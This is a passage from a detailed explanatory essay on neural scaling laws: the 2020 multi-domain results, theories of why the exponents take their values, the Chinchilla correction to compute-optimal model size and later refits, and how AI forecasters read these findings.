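The language figure of 1.9 million describes the total loss, because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss for text and so did not subtract it. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the exponent α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If three quarters of the loss were irreducible, a true exponent of 0.20 would look like 0.05.

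Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured the effect of leaving out the constant on six Pythia language models. It nearly halved the model-size exponent and made the error of the fit almost ten times larger. They expect that it had the same effect on the 0.070 in the table. They also refitted the 2022 data of Hoffmann and colleagues with a constant, and got compute exponents of 0.16 and 0.178 by two methods. At these exponents, halving the loss above the constant takes 76 or 49 times as much compute, which would put language next to mathematics.

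That is probably right for large training runs, but it can't describe the whole language trend. One of the refits puts the floor at 1.82 nats per token. Suppose a curve with that floor and an exponent of 0.178 meets the GPT-3 trend at 1 PF-day, where the loss is about 2.6 nats. At a millionth of a PF-day, the curve gives 10.6 nats, while the trend gives 5.0. The two sets of experiments used different text and tokens, but the gap is large. Nobody has yet produced a single language exponent that can be compared with the others over the full range.

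The best networks for images and mathematics were also much deeper and thinner than those for text. Loss follows a power law with position in text and across frames in video, but not with position in images. Henighan and colleagues concluded that power laws within the sequence depend on the data, while the form of the laws for compute and model size largely does not.

### Cutting the data into smaller pieces

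Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma had already proposed an explanation in April 2020, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A photograph of a chair has thousands of pixel values, but if only the camera angle and the lighting change, a few numbers determine all of them. The possible photographs then form a curved surface, or manifold, and the count of those numbers is its intrinsic dimension, d. The paper suggests that a network finds such a surface and uses extra parameters to divide it more finely.

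1. Divide a d-dimensional space into cubes with sides of length s. This takes N = s^−d cubes. A simple model spends one parameter on each, to store a constant guess.
2. If the true answer changes smoothly, the guess is wrong by an amount proportional to s. The squared error is then proportional to s², or N^(−2/d).
3. Many neural networks fit a sloping piece in each region instead of a flat one. The mistake shrinks to s² and its square to s⁴, which gives N^(−4/d).
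4. Near the right answer, cross-entropy behaves like squared error once the entropy is subtracted, so the exponent is again 4/d.

Halving the side of every cube takes 2^d times as many parameters. For d = 50 that is about 10^15, which would explain why the power law holds over so many orders of magnitude.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training small "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and it was very close to 4/α. When they replaced squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed as predicted. A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 also matched the prediction well.

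GPT-2 did not fit the prediction. The language exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows for this, since 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent and data with special structure can be easier to learn, but a lower limit is a much weaker prediction than an equality. Correcting for the floor in the loss makes the mismatch worse, because Barkeshli and colleagues' refit gives a model-size exponent of 0.35, which would imply only about 12 dimensions. They also point out that text consists of discrete tokens, which have no obvious manifold.

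Applied to the 2020 fits, the rule gives about 17 dimensions for 8×8 images, 31 for 32×32 images, 17 for video and 25 for mathematics. The increase with image size makes sense, but these numbers are calculated from the exponents, so testing the rule would require separate measurements of d. The same limitation applies to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which infers at least 7.4 dimensions for molecules from a data exponent of 0.54.

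### Noise and resolution

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Sharma et al., 2021) extended the theory to dataset size and separated two sources of error.

In the variance-limited regime, the model has far more data than parameters, and the error comes from the randomness of the training sample. A different random sample of D examples would shift the trained network by about 1/√D. Since the loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises it by an amount proportional to the shift squared, or 1/D. The exponent is therefore 1 for any smooth problem, as with Cho's biased coin. Similarly, a very wide network trained on little data has an excess loss proportional to one over its width.

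In the resolution-limited regime, there are too few examples or parameters to capture the detail of the data. With D examples spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent again depends on d. Large networks usually train in this regime, which is why their exponents are well below 1 and differ between datasets.

Bahri and colleagues tested whether the exponent depends on the inputs or the task. They merged the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones, which changed the error but not the exponent. Adding random noise to the images in another dataset changed the exponent a lot. Both results fit the idea that networks mostly learn the structure of their inputs. But the match between exponent and dimension was much less clear on real images than in the teacher-student experiments.

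They also found both regimes in linear models that adjust only the weights on a fixed set of random features. Rohin Shah, who covered both papers in the Alignment Newsletter, thought that any theory of scaling would have to assume some kind of simplicity in the world, and that a low-dimensional surface was a natural place to start.

### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, removed even the smooth surface. The learner in this model keeps a list of every item it has seen, with the right label for each. It answers perfectly when an item comes up again and fails on anything new. Its error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next item is new:

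error = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^n

where θᵢ is the frequency of item i. Suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a frequency above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+a)) most common ones. The items beyond that rank have a combined frequency proportional to that rank raised to the power −a. So

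error ∝ n^−β, with β = a/(1 + a)

The exponent is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.091 for a = 0.1. The second value is close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for text, but Hutter chose a = 0.1 as an illustration, so the match is not evidence for the model.

Not every distribution gives such a curve. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall off exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, faster than in most experiments. Hutter argues that exponents below one half need data of unlimited complexity, where there is always something rarer left to learn. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but believes it captures at least one true reason for the observed laws.

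Later work supports the idea in some settings. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) use Zipf's law to derive a scaling law for the width of a model that looks only at the previous token and uses fixed random embeddings. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two text collections. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) recovers Hutter's exponent for classification in data built from nested rules, but finds that Zipf's law does not change the exponent for next-token prediction in the same data. This is a problem for Hutter's model as an explanation of the 2020 results, nearly all of which come from next-token prediction.

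### Predicting an exponent from text

Until 2026, no theory had predicted a language model's scaling exponent from measurements of its training text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for dataset size from two properties of text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^−γ.

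A sample of D tokens measures each correlation with a random error of about 1/√D. A correlation stands out from this noise only up to a distance n* proportional to D^(1/(2β)), and a model can't learn to use context from further back. If it quickly learns to make good use of everything nearer, its remaining excess loss is proportional to (n*)^−γ, or

D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so ten times more data should make the usable context 3.7 times longer. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText-103. Transformers trained from scratch on the two datasets matched both predictions within the estimated errors, with no constants adjusted to fit the curves.

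This is the strongest quantitative result among the theories, but it covers a small range. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The comparison also uses the slope of the whole loss, without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor, and their data exponents for text average between 0.4 and 0.5. The theory may therefore predict an apparent slope over a limited range. It also can't apply directly to the image results, because the loss on pixels does not fall as a power law with position.

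*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) makes a related argument, from word frequencies to vocabulary growth, then to entropy, and finally to the scaling law. It does not explain why the entropy of language follows a power law.

### Power laws from data that has none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contains none. They drew a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated walks that moved at each step to a random neighbouring point. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law. They trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next point, and its loss still followed a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted far worse, with a squared error about 7 times larger for model size and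 24 times larger for data. Counting how often each point follows another would have given a data exponent of 1, so the Transformer improved more slowly with added data than counting would have.

As the data became gradually more like language, the model-size exponent fell from 0.98 for text in which each token depends only on the one before, to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer Transformer, and to about 0.50 for text from a two-layer one and for real web pages. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. The model-size exponent also depended on how the network's initial weights and learning rates were set. On the same web text, it was about 0.35 with a standard method and about 0.5 with another.

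*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces the power law to the limited number of dimensions inside a network. A language model represents more than 50,000 tokens as vectors of at most a few thousand numbers, so the vectors must overlap, which the paper calls superposition. When many vectors share m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is at least about 1/m, and this overlap makes the features they represent harder to tell apart. In a small model where most features overlapped, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the model stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, much as in Hutter's model.

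In four families of open language models, loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so the exponent for parameter count is about 0.36, near the 0.35 from the Chinchilla data. But Liu and colleagues did not solve their model exactly and have no theory of how depth contributes.

Other recent work also derives exponents that do not depend on the data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) obtains an exponent of one third for dataset size whenever a network has to put nearly all its probability on one option. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalises this into the hypothesis that the exponents are fixed and that changes in data or architecture affect only the coefficients.

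The image experiments are hard to reconcile with fixed exponents, because the model-size exponent dropped from 0.24 at 8×8 pixels to 0.13 at 32×32 in almost identical models. Part of the drop may come from the fitting, because a slightly higher floor gives a steeper exponent, and Finzi and colleagues' refit raised the floor at 32×32. A systematic refit of all the domains would be needed to find out. For now, theories based on the data explain the different exponents more naturally, while Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks show that the common form needs no special data.

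### Simple learners and general intelligence

A list of memorised answers, a linear model on random features and a small Transformer predicting a random walk can all produce power laws. None of them has anything like general intelligence, and the first, Hutter's learner, can't generalise at all. Finding the same curve in images, video and mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the networks share some general ability.

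The exponent is more informative than the curve's shape because it determines how much compute further progress takes. Compute routinely grows 38-fold between generations of models, but not 1,024-fold. Tests on downstream tasks are more informative still, since the shape of the pixel curve could not have shown that ImageNet performance would keep improving. Bahri and colleagues raise the possibility of counting only improvements "modulo scale" as real progress, meaning improvements beyond what extending an existing curve would give.

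A power law may be easy to produce in a suitable setting, but this did not guarantee that one trainable design would produce useful ones in all these domains. Hutter's learner would make no progress on photographs, since it would hardly ever see exactly the same picture twice. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and linear methods with fixed features to have much worse exponents on language, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast for them. Bahri and colleagues found that networks that learn their own features improve noticeably faster than networks with random features.

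Henighan and colleagues needed only small changes to width, depth and learning rate to move the Transformer from one kind of data to another. In 2020, a design developed for text could well have stalled on raw pixels or failed to learn arithmetic from examples. Its success is evidence that researchers did not need a new architecture for each domain, and would have been just as impressive if the curves had followed another smooth shape. It does not show that a large enough Transformer can learn everything in the data, since even the curves fitted to the mathematics results level off above zero.

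## The shared rule for model size and its later correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model for a short time or a smaller one for longer. Henighan and colleagues found nearly the same rule for this choice in every domain they studied, which surprised them more than the power laws in the loss did. Later experiments showed that the rule was wrong for text.

### Reading the best size off the training curves

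While each model trained, the team recorded its loss and the compute it had used so far. A small model's loss falls early and then flattens. A large model's loss falls later, because every update costs more, but it ends up lower. When all the curves for one domain are on the same graph, their lower edge gives the lowest loss that any model reached for each amount of compute. The model whose curve touches the edge at a given budget has the best size for that budget. On logarithmic axes these best sizes lay close to a straight line, so

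N_opt ∝ C^a

with a between 0.64 and 0.75.

Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so if the number of parameters N grows as C^a, the number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). With a = 0.7, a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model with 25 times more parameters on 4 times more tokens, and data grows only as about N^0.4. If a were 0.5, parameters and tokens would both grow tenfold. The team concluded that most of a growing budget should go to larger models, and noted that this ran somewhat counter to conventional wisdom.

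In the table below, the last two columns follow from the fits by arithmetic.

| Domain | Exponent a | Best size at 1 PF-day (millions of parameters) | Tokens per parameter at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.73 | 1,300 | 9 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.64 | 310 | 150 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.75 | 310 | 150 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.65 | 210 | 330 |
| Images, 16×16 codes | 0.64 | 280 | 180 |
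| Images, 32×32 codes | 0.70 | 260 | 210 |
| Caption to image | 0.70 | 260 | 210 |
| Image to caption | 0.72 | 180 | 420 |
| Video | 0.71 | 300 | 160 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 110 | 1,300 |

Henighan and colleagues took the language exponent from Kaplan and colleagues instead of measuring it again. In the other domains, the best model size at 1 PF-day varies only threefold, so the lines, which have similar slopes, also lie close together.

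The rule also implies that tokens per parameter fall as compute budgets grow. For 16×16 images, the ratio would drop to one at about 20,000 PF-days. Henighan and colleagues cautioned that they had not yet trained models in the range where the rule would give far fewer tokens than parameters.

### Two laws that cannot both hold

The language laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute and data contradict each other beyond roughly 10,000 PF-days, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. A training run that processes D tokens sees at most D different tokens, so it cannot beat the best loss achievable on a dataset of that size. By the compute law, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%. The rule for model size gives the larger model 1.9 times as many tokens, which by the data law lowers the best achievable loss by only 6%.

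Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in 8×8 and 16×16 images. For 16×16 images, the number of tokens in an efficient run doubles only when compute grows about 15-fold. They could not say precisely where the two trends cross, because a 5% change in the model-size exponent moves that point a great deal.

They proposed that the compute law would bend. In their experiments, larger models learned more from each token, and their training curves came closer to the limit set by the data law. A small model learns only a small part of what can be learned from a set of tokens in one pass, so enlarging the model is an efficient way to learn more from the same tokens. Once a model learns nearly everything in a single pass, only new data helps much.

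Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that efficient training stops while the loss is still about 10% above the value the same model would eventually reach. The reasoning behind the rule no longer applies to a model that gets closer than 10% on its first pass through the data. In the plot for language, the curve for the full GPT-3 was already near the limit.

On this account, the C^0.7 rule for model size was right for the models of 2020, and data would become more important at some scale beyond GPT-3. Henighan and colleagues presented this as a plausible hypothesis and did not test it.

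### Chinchilla

The correction came in 2022, and it applied to small models too. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and read the best sizes off the lower edge of the curves. This gave 0.50.
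2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest final loss. This gave 0.49.
3. They fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs and calculated the best size from the formula. This gave 0.46.

The third method works because, at the best size, moving a little compute from data to parameters leaves the loss unchanged. With compute fixed at 6ND, this happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and solving for N gives a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with both exponents near 0.35, the ratio is 20 if B is about 2.85 times A.

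The third estimate contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from the published graphs and found that the original formula fitted it poorly. The reported uncertainty was also so small that achieving it would have taken hundreds of thousands of runs. Their own fit gives an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

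Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, DeepMind's existing model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, about 6,700 PF-days, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla's larger training set may have included more of the test material, though its advantage was broad, and the comparison covered only one pair of large models.

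Under the 2022 rule, GPT-3 was badly undertrained. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but a model of that size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens. The 2020 rule gives a trillion parameters as the best model size for about 10,000 PF-days of compute, while the 2022 rule gives that size for about 1.5 million PF-days.

The change nearly removes the contradiction between the compute and data laws. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the limit set by the data law of Kaplan and colleagues falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of their compute law. This is only a rough check, because both exponents come from the same early experiments. But it suggests that the rule for model size caused much of the conflict, and that no change of regime beyond GPT-3 is needed to explain that part. The fixed budgets in the second method ran from 0.07 to 35 PF-days, far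 below the 10,000 PF-days where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down.

### Why the first estimate was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 language experiments used one long schedule for every model and treated readings taken partway through, when the rate was still high, as results for shorter runs. This makes a short run look worse than it would with a schedule matched to its length.

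In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the old result and then removing its possible faults one at a time. They used two web text datasets and models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
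| Counting the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned batch size and learning rate, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.

The largest single drop came from counting the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out along with the embeddings. With about 50,000 possible tokens, this layer is much larger than the rest of a small network. Leaving it out removes 94% of the parameters in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but only 8% in the largest. Small models therefore appear to have far fewer parameters and use far less compute than they do, which makes the line from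 small to large too steep. If the true exponent were exactly 0.5 across this range of sizes, miscounting the parameters and compute of the same models would raise the measured exponent to about 0.6, even before the error changed which model looks best for each compute budget.

The old set-up used the same warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises from zero, for every model: 3,000 updates, or 1.6 billion tokens. Some of the smallest models had to train for longer than was efficient just to get past it. As a result, small compute budgets seemed to need a lot of data, and larger ones seemed to need only a little more. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

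The last correction was to adjust the training settings for each model's size. A batch is the set of examples that a network processes before each update. The old batch of half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred updates. The best batch for the 5-million-parameter model was about 40,000 tokens.

Matching the learning rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached about 0.5 with no decay. This is strong evidence against the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues gave, although decay does lower the loss. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour the answer they found, but they estimated that perfect tuning would change the exponent by less than 0.032.

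Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from the formula fitted to the Chinchilla data, removed the embeddings from the parameter count, and simulated models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had used. Although the formula has an exponent of about 0.5, the simulated data gave 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. They then trained five tiny models on books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

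Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting and do not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues show in larger experiments that this problem is substantial. Both studies put the true exponent for text near 0.5.

### Whether the same faults affected images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues counted parameters the same way as Kaplan and colleagues and used a 3,000-update warm-up for every model in every domain. They chose a learning rate for each model size but made no correction for batch size, which would have required extra experiments in each domain. Because these choices could have biased the results in every domain in the same way, the agreement between domains does not show that the exponent of 0.7 is correct.

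Porian and colleagues suspect such an error. When they kept the old count and the long warm-up but tuned the other settings, their text models gave an exponent of 0.72. That is close to the 2020 values, and the set-up resembles the one Henighan and colleagues used.

But the parameter count is a weaker explanation for raw pixels. A pixel model chooses among 256 colour values, so its output layer is about 200 times smaller than that of a text model of the same width. Using the dimensions in the 2020 paper, the output layer would make up about 14% of an image model with 100,000 other parameters and 4% of one with 800,000. In a text model of the same width as the smaller image model, it would make up 97%. VQ codes, which the team also used for video, are a larger set than the colour values, and their output layer would be in between, at about 40% of a model with 800,000 other parameters.

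The warm-up also varied in length. An image batch always held 128 pictures, so 3,000 updates covered about 74 million tokens at 8×8 pixels, compared with 1.6 billion for video and mathematics. If these two faults explained the whole excess over 0.5, the exponents should be lowest where the faults were smallest. The 8×8 images do have one of the lowest exponents, 0.64. But the 16×16 images have the highest, even though they use the same 256 colour values and their warm-up was one-fifth as long as that for video. Each exponent comes from a line fitted to at most seven model sizes, so the differences may be noise. A shared error probably raised at least some of the exponents, but nobody can calculate the corrected values from the published fits.

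### Later measurements for video and images

Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar balance between model size and the amount of training data for other kinds of data, but they tested only text and code. In 2024, Porian and colleagues still called it an open problem whether the Chinchilla rule holds for vision.

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test for video in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*. They used 8.6 years of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge* to train autoregressive Transformers as world models, which predict what happens next in an environment after a given action. As in the 2020 video experiments, a separate network first turned each frame into a grid of codes. Unlike in those experiments, the input included the player's controller actions, the learning rate stayed constant, and the parameter count included the embeddings.

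The exponent was 0.49 with 256 codes per frame, the same number of codes as in 2020, and 0.62 with 540 codes. A second fitting method gave 0.52 and 0.78, so the value for 540 codes is much less certain. The team also used the 256-code law to predict the best model size and training length for a run with ten times more compute, and an 894-million-parameter model came close to the prediction.

Pearce and colleagues found the same effect of compression in other data. In recordings of a robot arm, the exponent rose as they divided each image into more codes. In a small experiment on books, it was 0.66 with single characters and 0.44 with GPT-2's longer tokens. Henighan and colleagues had seen no effect of the encoding, though their own exponent for 64×64 images was also higher with more codes (0.64 with 256 and 0.70 with 1,024).

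Some of the high exponents from 2020 may therefore be real. Raw pixels and single characters are lightly compressed, and the mathematics experiments used single characters. Their exponent of 0.69 is close to the 0.66 for books, but none of these later studies measured the exponent for mathematics problems again.

The exponent also depends on what the model has to predict. Pearce and colleagues trained models on the same game to predict the player's next action instead of the next frame. They got an exponent of 0.32 with 540 codes per frame, and 0.66 when a small network summarised each frame as a single input. They explain the lower value partly by the training signal, since the model had to predict only the actions, which were about 3% of the tokens in each step.

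In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied models that generate video by removing noise. They first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size and data, then measured an exponent of 0.41. Their reported errors imply an exponent of about 0.52 when these settings are fixed, so poor tuning favoured overly large models, as it had for text. At 10^22 operations, the best model size under the tuned law was about 40% smaller, with similar loss. But diffusion models are trained on a different objective from next-token prediction, so we cannot use this result to infer what the 2020 video exponent should have been.

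The data exponents that Tong and colleagues reported in 2026 imply 0.37 for vision, again with diffusion. The closest repeat of the raw-pixel experiments is a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that the best balance between model size and data depended on the resolution and the goal.

The evidence from these studies is strongest against using a single exponent of 0.7 in all cases, since the later values range from 0.32 to 0.66 under the preferred fits. It does not show that 0.5 is the right exponent everywhere. A developer working with a new kind of data or a new encoding would have to measure the exponent.

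### What survived the correction

For text, the Chinchilla rule replaced the old one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb. Many developers now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. The rule minimises only training compute, a limitation that Henighan and colleagues had already pointed out in a footnote.

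Researchers are still refining the formula for the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted earlier formulas to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters and used them to predict the loss of runs with other ratios. Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50% of the variation on average, and the Chinchilla formula explained 78%. In one set of runs in *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting the loss of larger models.

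Hoffmann, Porian, Pearce, Yin and their colleagues all still found that loss fell smoothly after they changed the method, and several of them used this trend to predict larger runs successfully. Loss can fall smoothly even under a wrong rule for model size because it changes little near the best size. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 nats per token and Chinchilla's is 1.97. That gap of just over 1% would be hard to see on a graph, but a well-balanced model could match Gopher's loss with roughly half the compute.

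In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the old faults also happened to offset one another in the curve of loss against compute. The long warm-up and large batches raised the loss of small models, while leaving out the output layer understated the compute those models used. The uncorrected curve therefore almost matched the fully corrected one.

The slope of the curve for text is less certain. Pearce and Song showed that fitting methods explain most of the gap between the old compute exponent of 0.057 and the 0.155 to 0.178 fitted to the Chinchilla data. When they applied the old method of counting parameters, the old range of model sizes and a formula without a floor on the loss to the Chinchilla law, they got 0.066 to 0.069. The fits for images, video and mathematics included a floor, which avoided that part of the problem, but they still used the old method of counting parameters.

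## What forecasters did with the results

Several of the best-known forecasts of the period appeared before October 2020, while OpenAI had published scaling laws only for language. Responses to the later papers included enthusiasm, doubt and at least one worked calculation. Two prominent forecasters, Alex Irpan and Ajeya Cotra, moved their predicted dates closer in the following years, but they mostly gave other reasons for doing so.

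### Forecasts that came first

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, argued that intelligence may be little more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. Gwern had suspected that the language curves would bend by about 100 billion parameters, which would have made larger models hard to justify. GPT-3 passed that size without a visible bend, and Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be both affordable and useful. Gwern has since revised the essay, so the current text does not reliably show what the first version covered.

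In August 2020, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) moved the date for a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence from 2045 to 2035, and the date for a 50% chance from 2050 to 2045. Irpan, who works on robot learning, defined artificial general intelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Irpan attributed the change to better research tools, faster progress in learning without labels, the results of GPT-3, and a new estimate that compute accounts for about 65% of progress instead of 50%.

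Irpan also emphasized an argument that readers later drew from the October paper, that one architecture could handle very different data and perhaps learn from all of it together. OpenAI had already used large Transformers to generate music, in MuseNet, and pictures, in image GPT. Neither was the best system of its kind, but both did well enough to suggest that the argument was right. Irpan's main worry was that learning without labels might work far better for language than for anything else. Two months later, Henighan and colleagues published evidence on that question.

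Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) also came before these results. Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote most of it before July 2020 and posted it in September. She explained the method to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, and assumes that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger. She then uses scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train a model of that size. Three versions of this calculation give very roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations, and the forecast is the date when somebody could afford that much compute.

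The new results could have changed the report's answer only slightly. Cotra had taken the relation between model size and data largely from Kaplan and colleagues, so she was already applying a law measured on text to a general system. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that her model gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 by a large but not astronomical amount would be enough. Complete proof that scaling works outside language could have raised that to 100% at most, a small change compared with the range of her training compute estimate, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra may also have known about the results early, since Henighan and colleagues thank her for discussion and feedback.

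### "Not a fluke"

Gwern's LessWrong summary of the October paper began, "GPT-3 was not a fluke nor language-specific". Gwern wrote that larger models did better on every kind of data in the study, and that pre-trained models carried their learning over to labelled tasks such as image classification. The first claim is a fair account of the loss curves, but the second generalises from ImageNet, the study's only labelled task outside language.

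Another reader added that the pattern was not specific to Transformers either, because LSTMs scale in a similar way. Gwern agreed but thought Transformers learn more from the same compute because they have direct access to the whole passage.

A forecaster can't get a date from a loss curve without knowing what loss would be low enough to matter. One commenter had already asked where human performance lies on the language curve, in order to extrapolate GPT-3's trend to that point. The commenter now asked the same about the other tasks. Henighan and colleagues had not measured human performance, so the new curves did not show it.

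A second commenter doubted that reaching the mark would mean much, because a model might predict text almost as well as a person and still be like an articulate amnesiac, unable to plan over long periods or discover new kinds of action. The commenter thought two or three breakthroughs would still be needed even if the curves continued. The commenter also argued that it is hard to imagine language without purposeful behaviour, or the reverse, because people have always had both.

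The first commenter thought the gap might be easy to close, since a developer could retrain a text predictor to act or combine it with a search through possible actions, as AlphaZero does. Even without that, a good predictor might automate enough jobs to pay for the remaining research. The second replied that Go has a small, fixed set of moves, whereas planning in the world involves actions that keep changing and consequences that may take decades. Both agreed that an excellent text predictor could arrive within ten years and have a large effect, though the second compared that effect to nuclear power's rather than the Industrial Revolution's.

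The new curves could not settle this disagreement, because both sides accepted them. Later evidence favours the first commenter on at least one point. In 2020, Irpan had also expected that giving a next-word predictor any sense of intent would be very difficult. But in January 2024, Irpan wrote that fine-tuning on enough examples of instructions, with the same training objective, had been enough to make a model behave as if it followed a user's intent.

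### Bergal's doubt and Shah's smooth scale

Asya Bergal and Rohin Shah discussed the October paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research that Shah edited. Bergal thought that most generative models probably followed smooth power laws. The common rule for model size surprised Bergal, who thought it suggested something more fundamental but did not yet understand what. Bergal also thought the ImageNet result supported the view that much of the learning an AI needs will come from unlabeled data.

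Bergal was "very unsure" that fine-tuning any generative model for which developers then had the data would produce transformative performance, even with five more orders of magnitude of compute, because the relation between a model's loss and its ability to do useful work was unknown. If Bergal was counting from GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days, that much compute would be about 3 × 10^28 operations, well below the lowest of Cotra's three estimates, 10^31. Bergal's doubt was therefore compatible with Cotra's forecast and gave no reason to move it earlier.

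In the same issue, Bergal contrasted the study with robotics research. Henighan and colleagues had chosen domains with plentiful data, while robotics has very little and still depends on algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Bergal left open the possibility that AI trained in data-rich domains might help robotics indirectly, by speeding up research on those algorithms.

Shah was most struck by how well the laws fitted, even for mathematics, which seems to need reasoning. Shah inferred that ability will rise smoothly on such tasks too, and that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of ability. One could instead reserve the word for algorithms that provably always give the right answer, but then people would hardly ever count as reasoning. Shah noted that the models were still far from the level most people would call reasoning. The trend might therefore still break and performance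 jump, but Shah "wouldn't bet on it".

This forecast covers the shape of progress but not its speed. Someone who accepts it should expect more warning before a system becomes very capable, whether that happens in ten years or fifty.

### A method for extrapolating GPT-3

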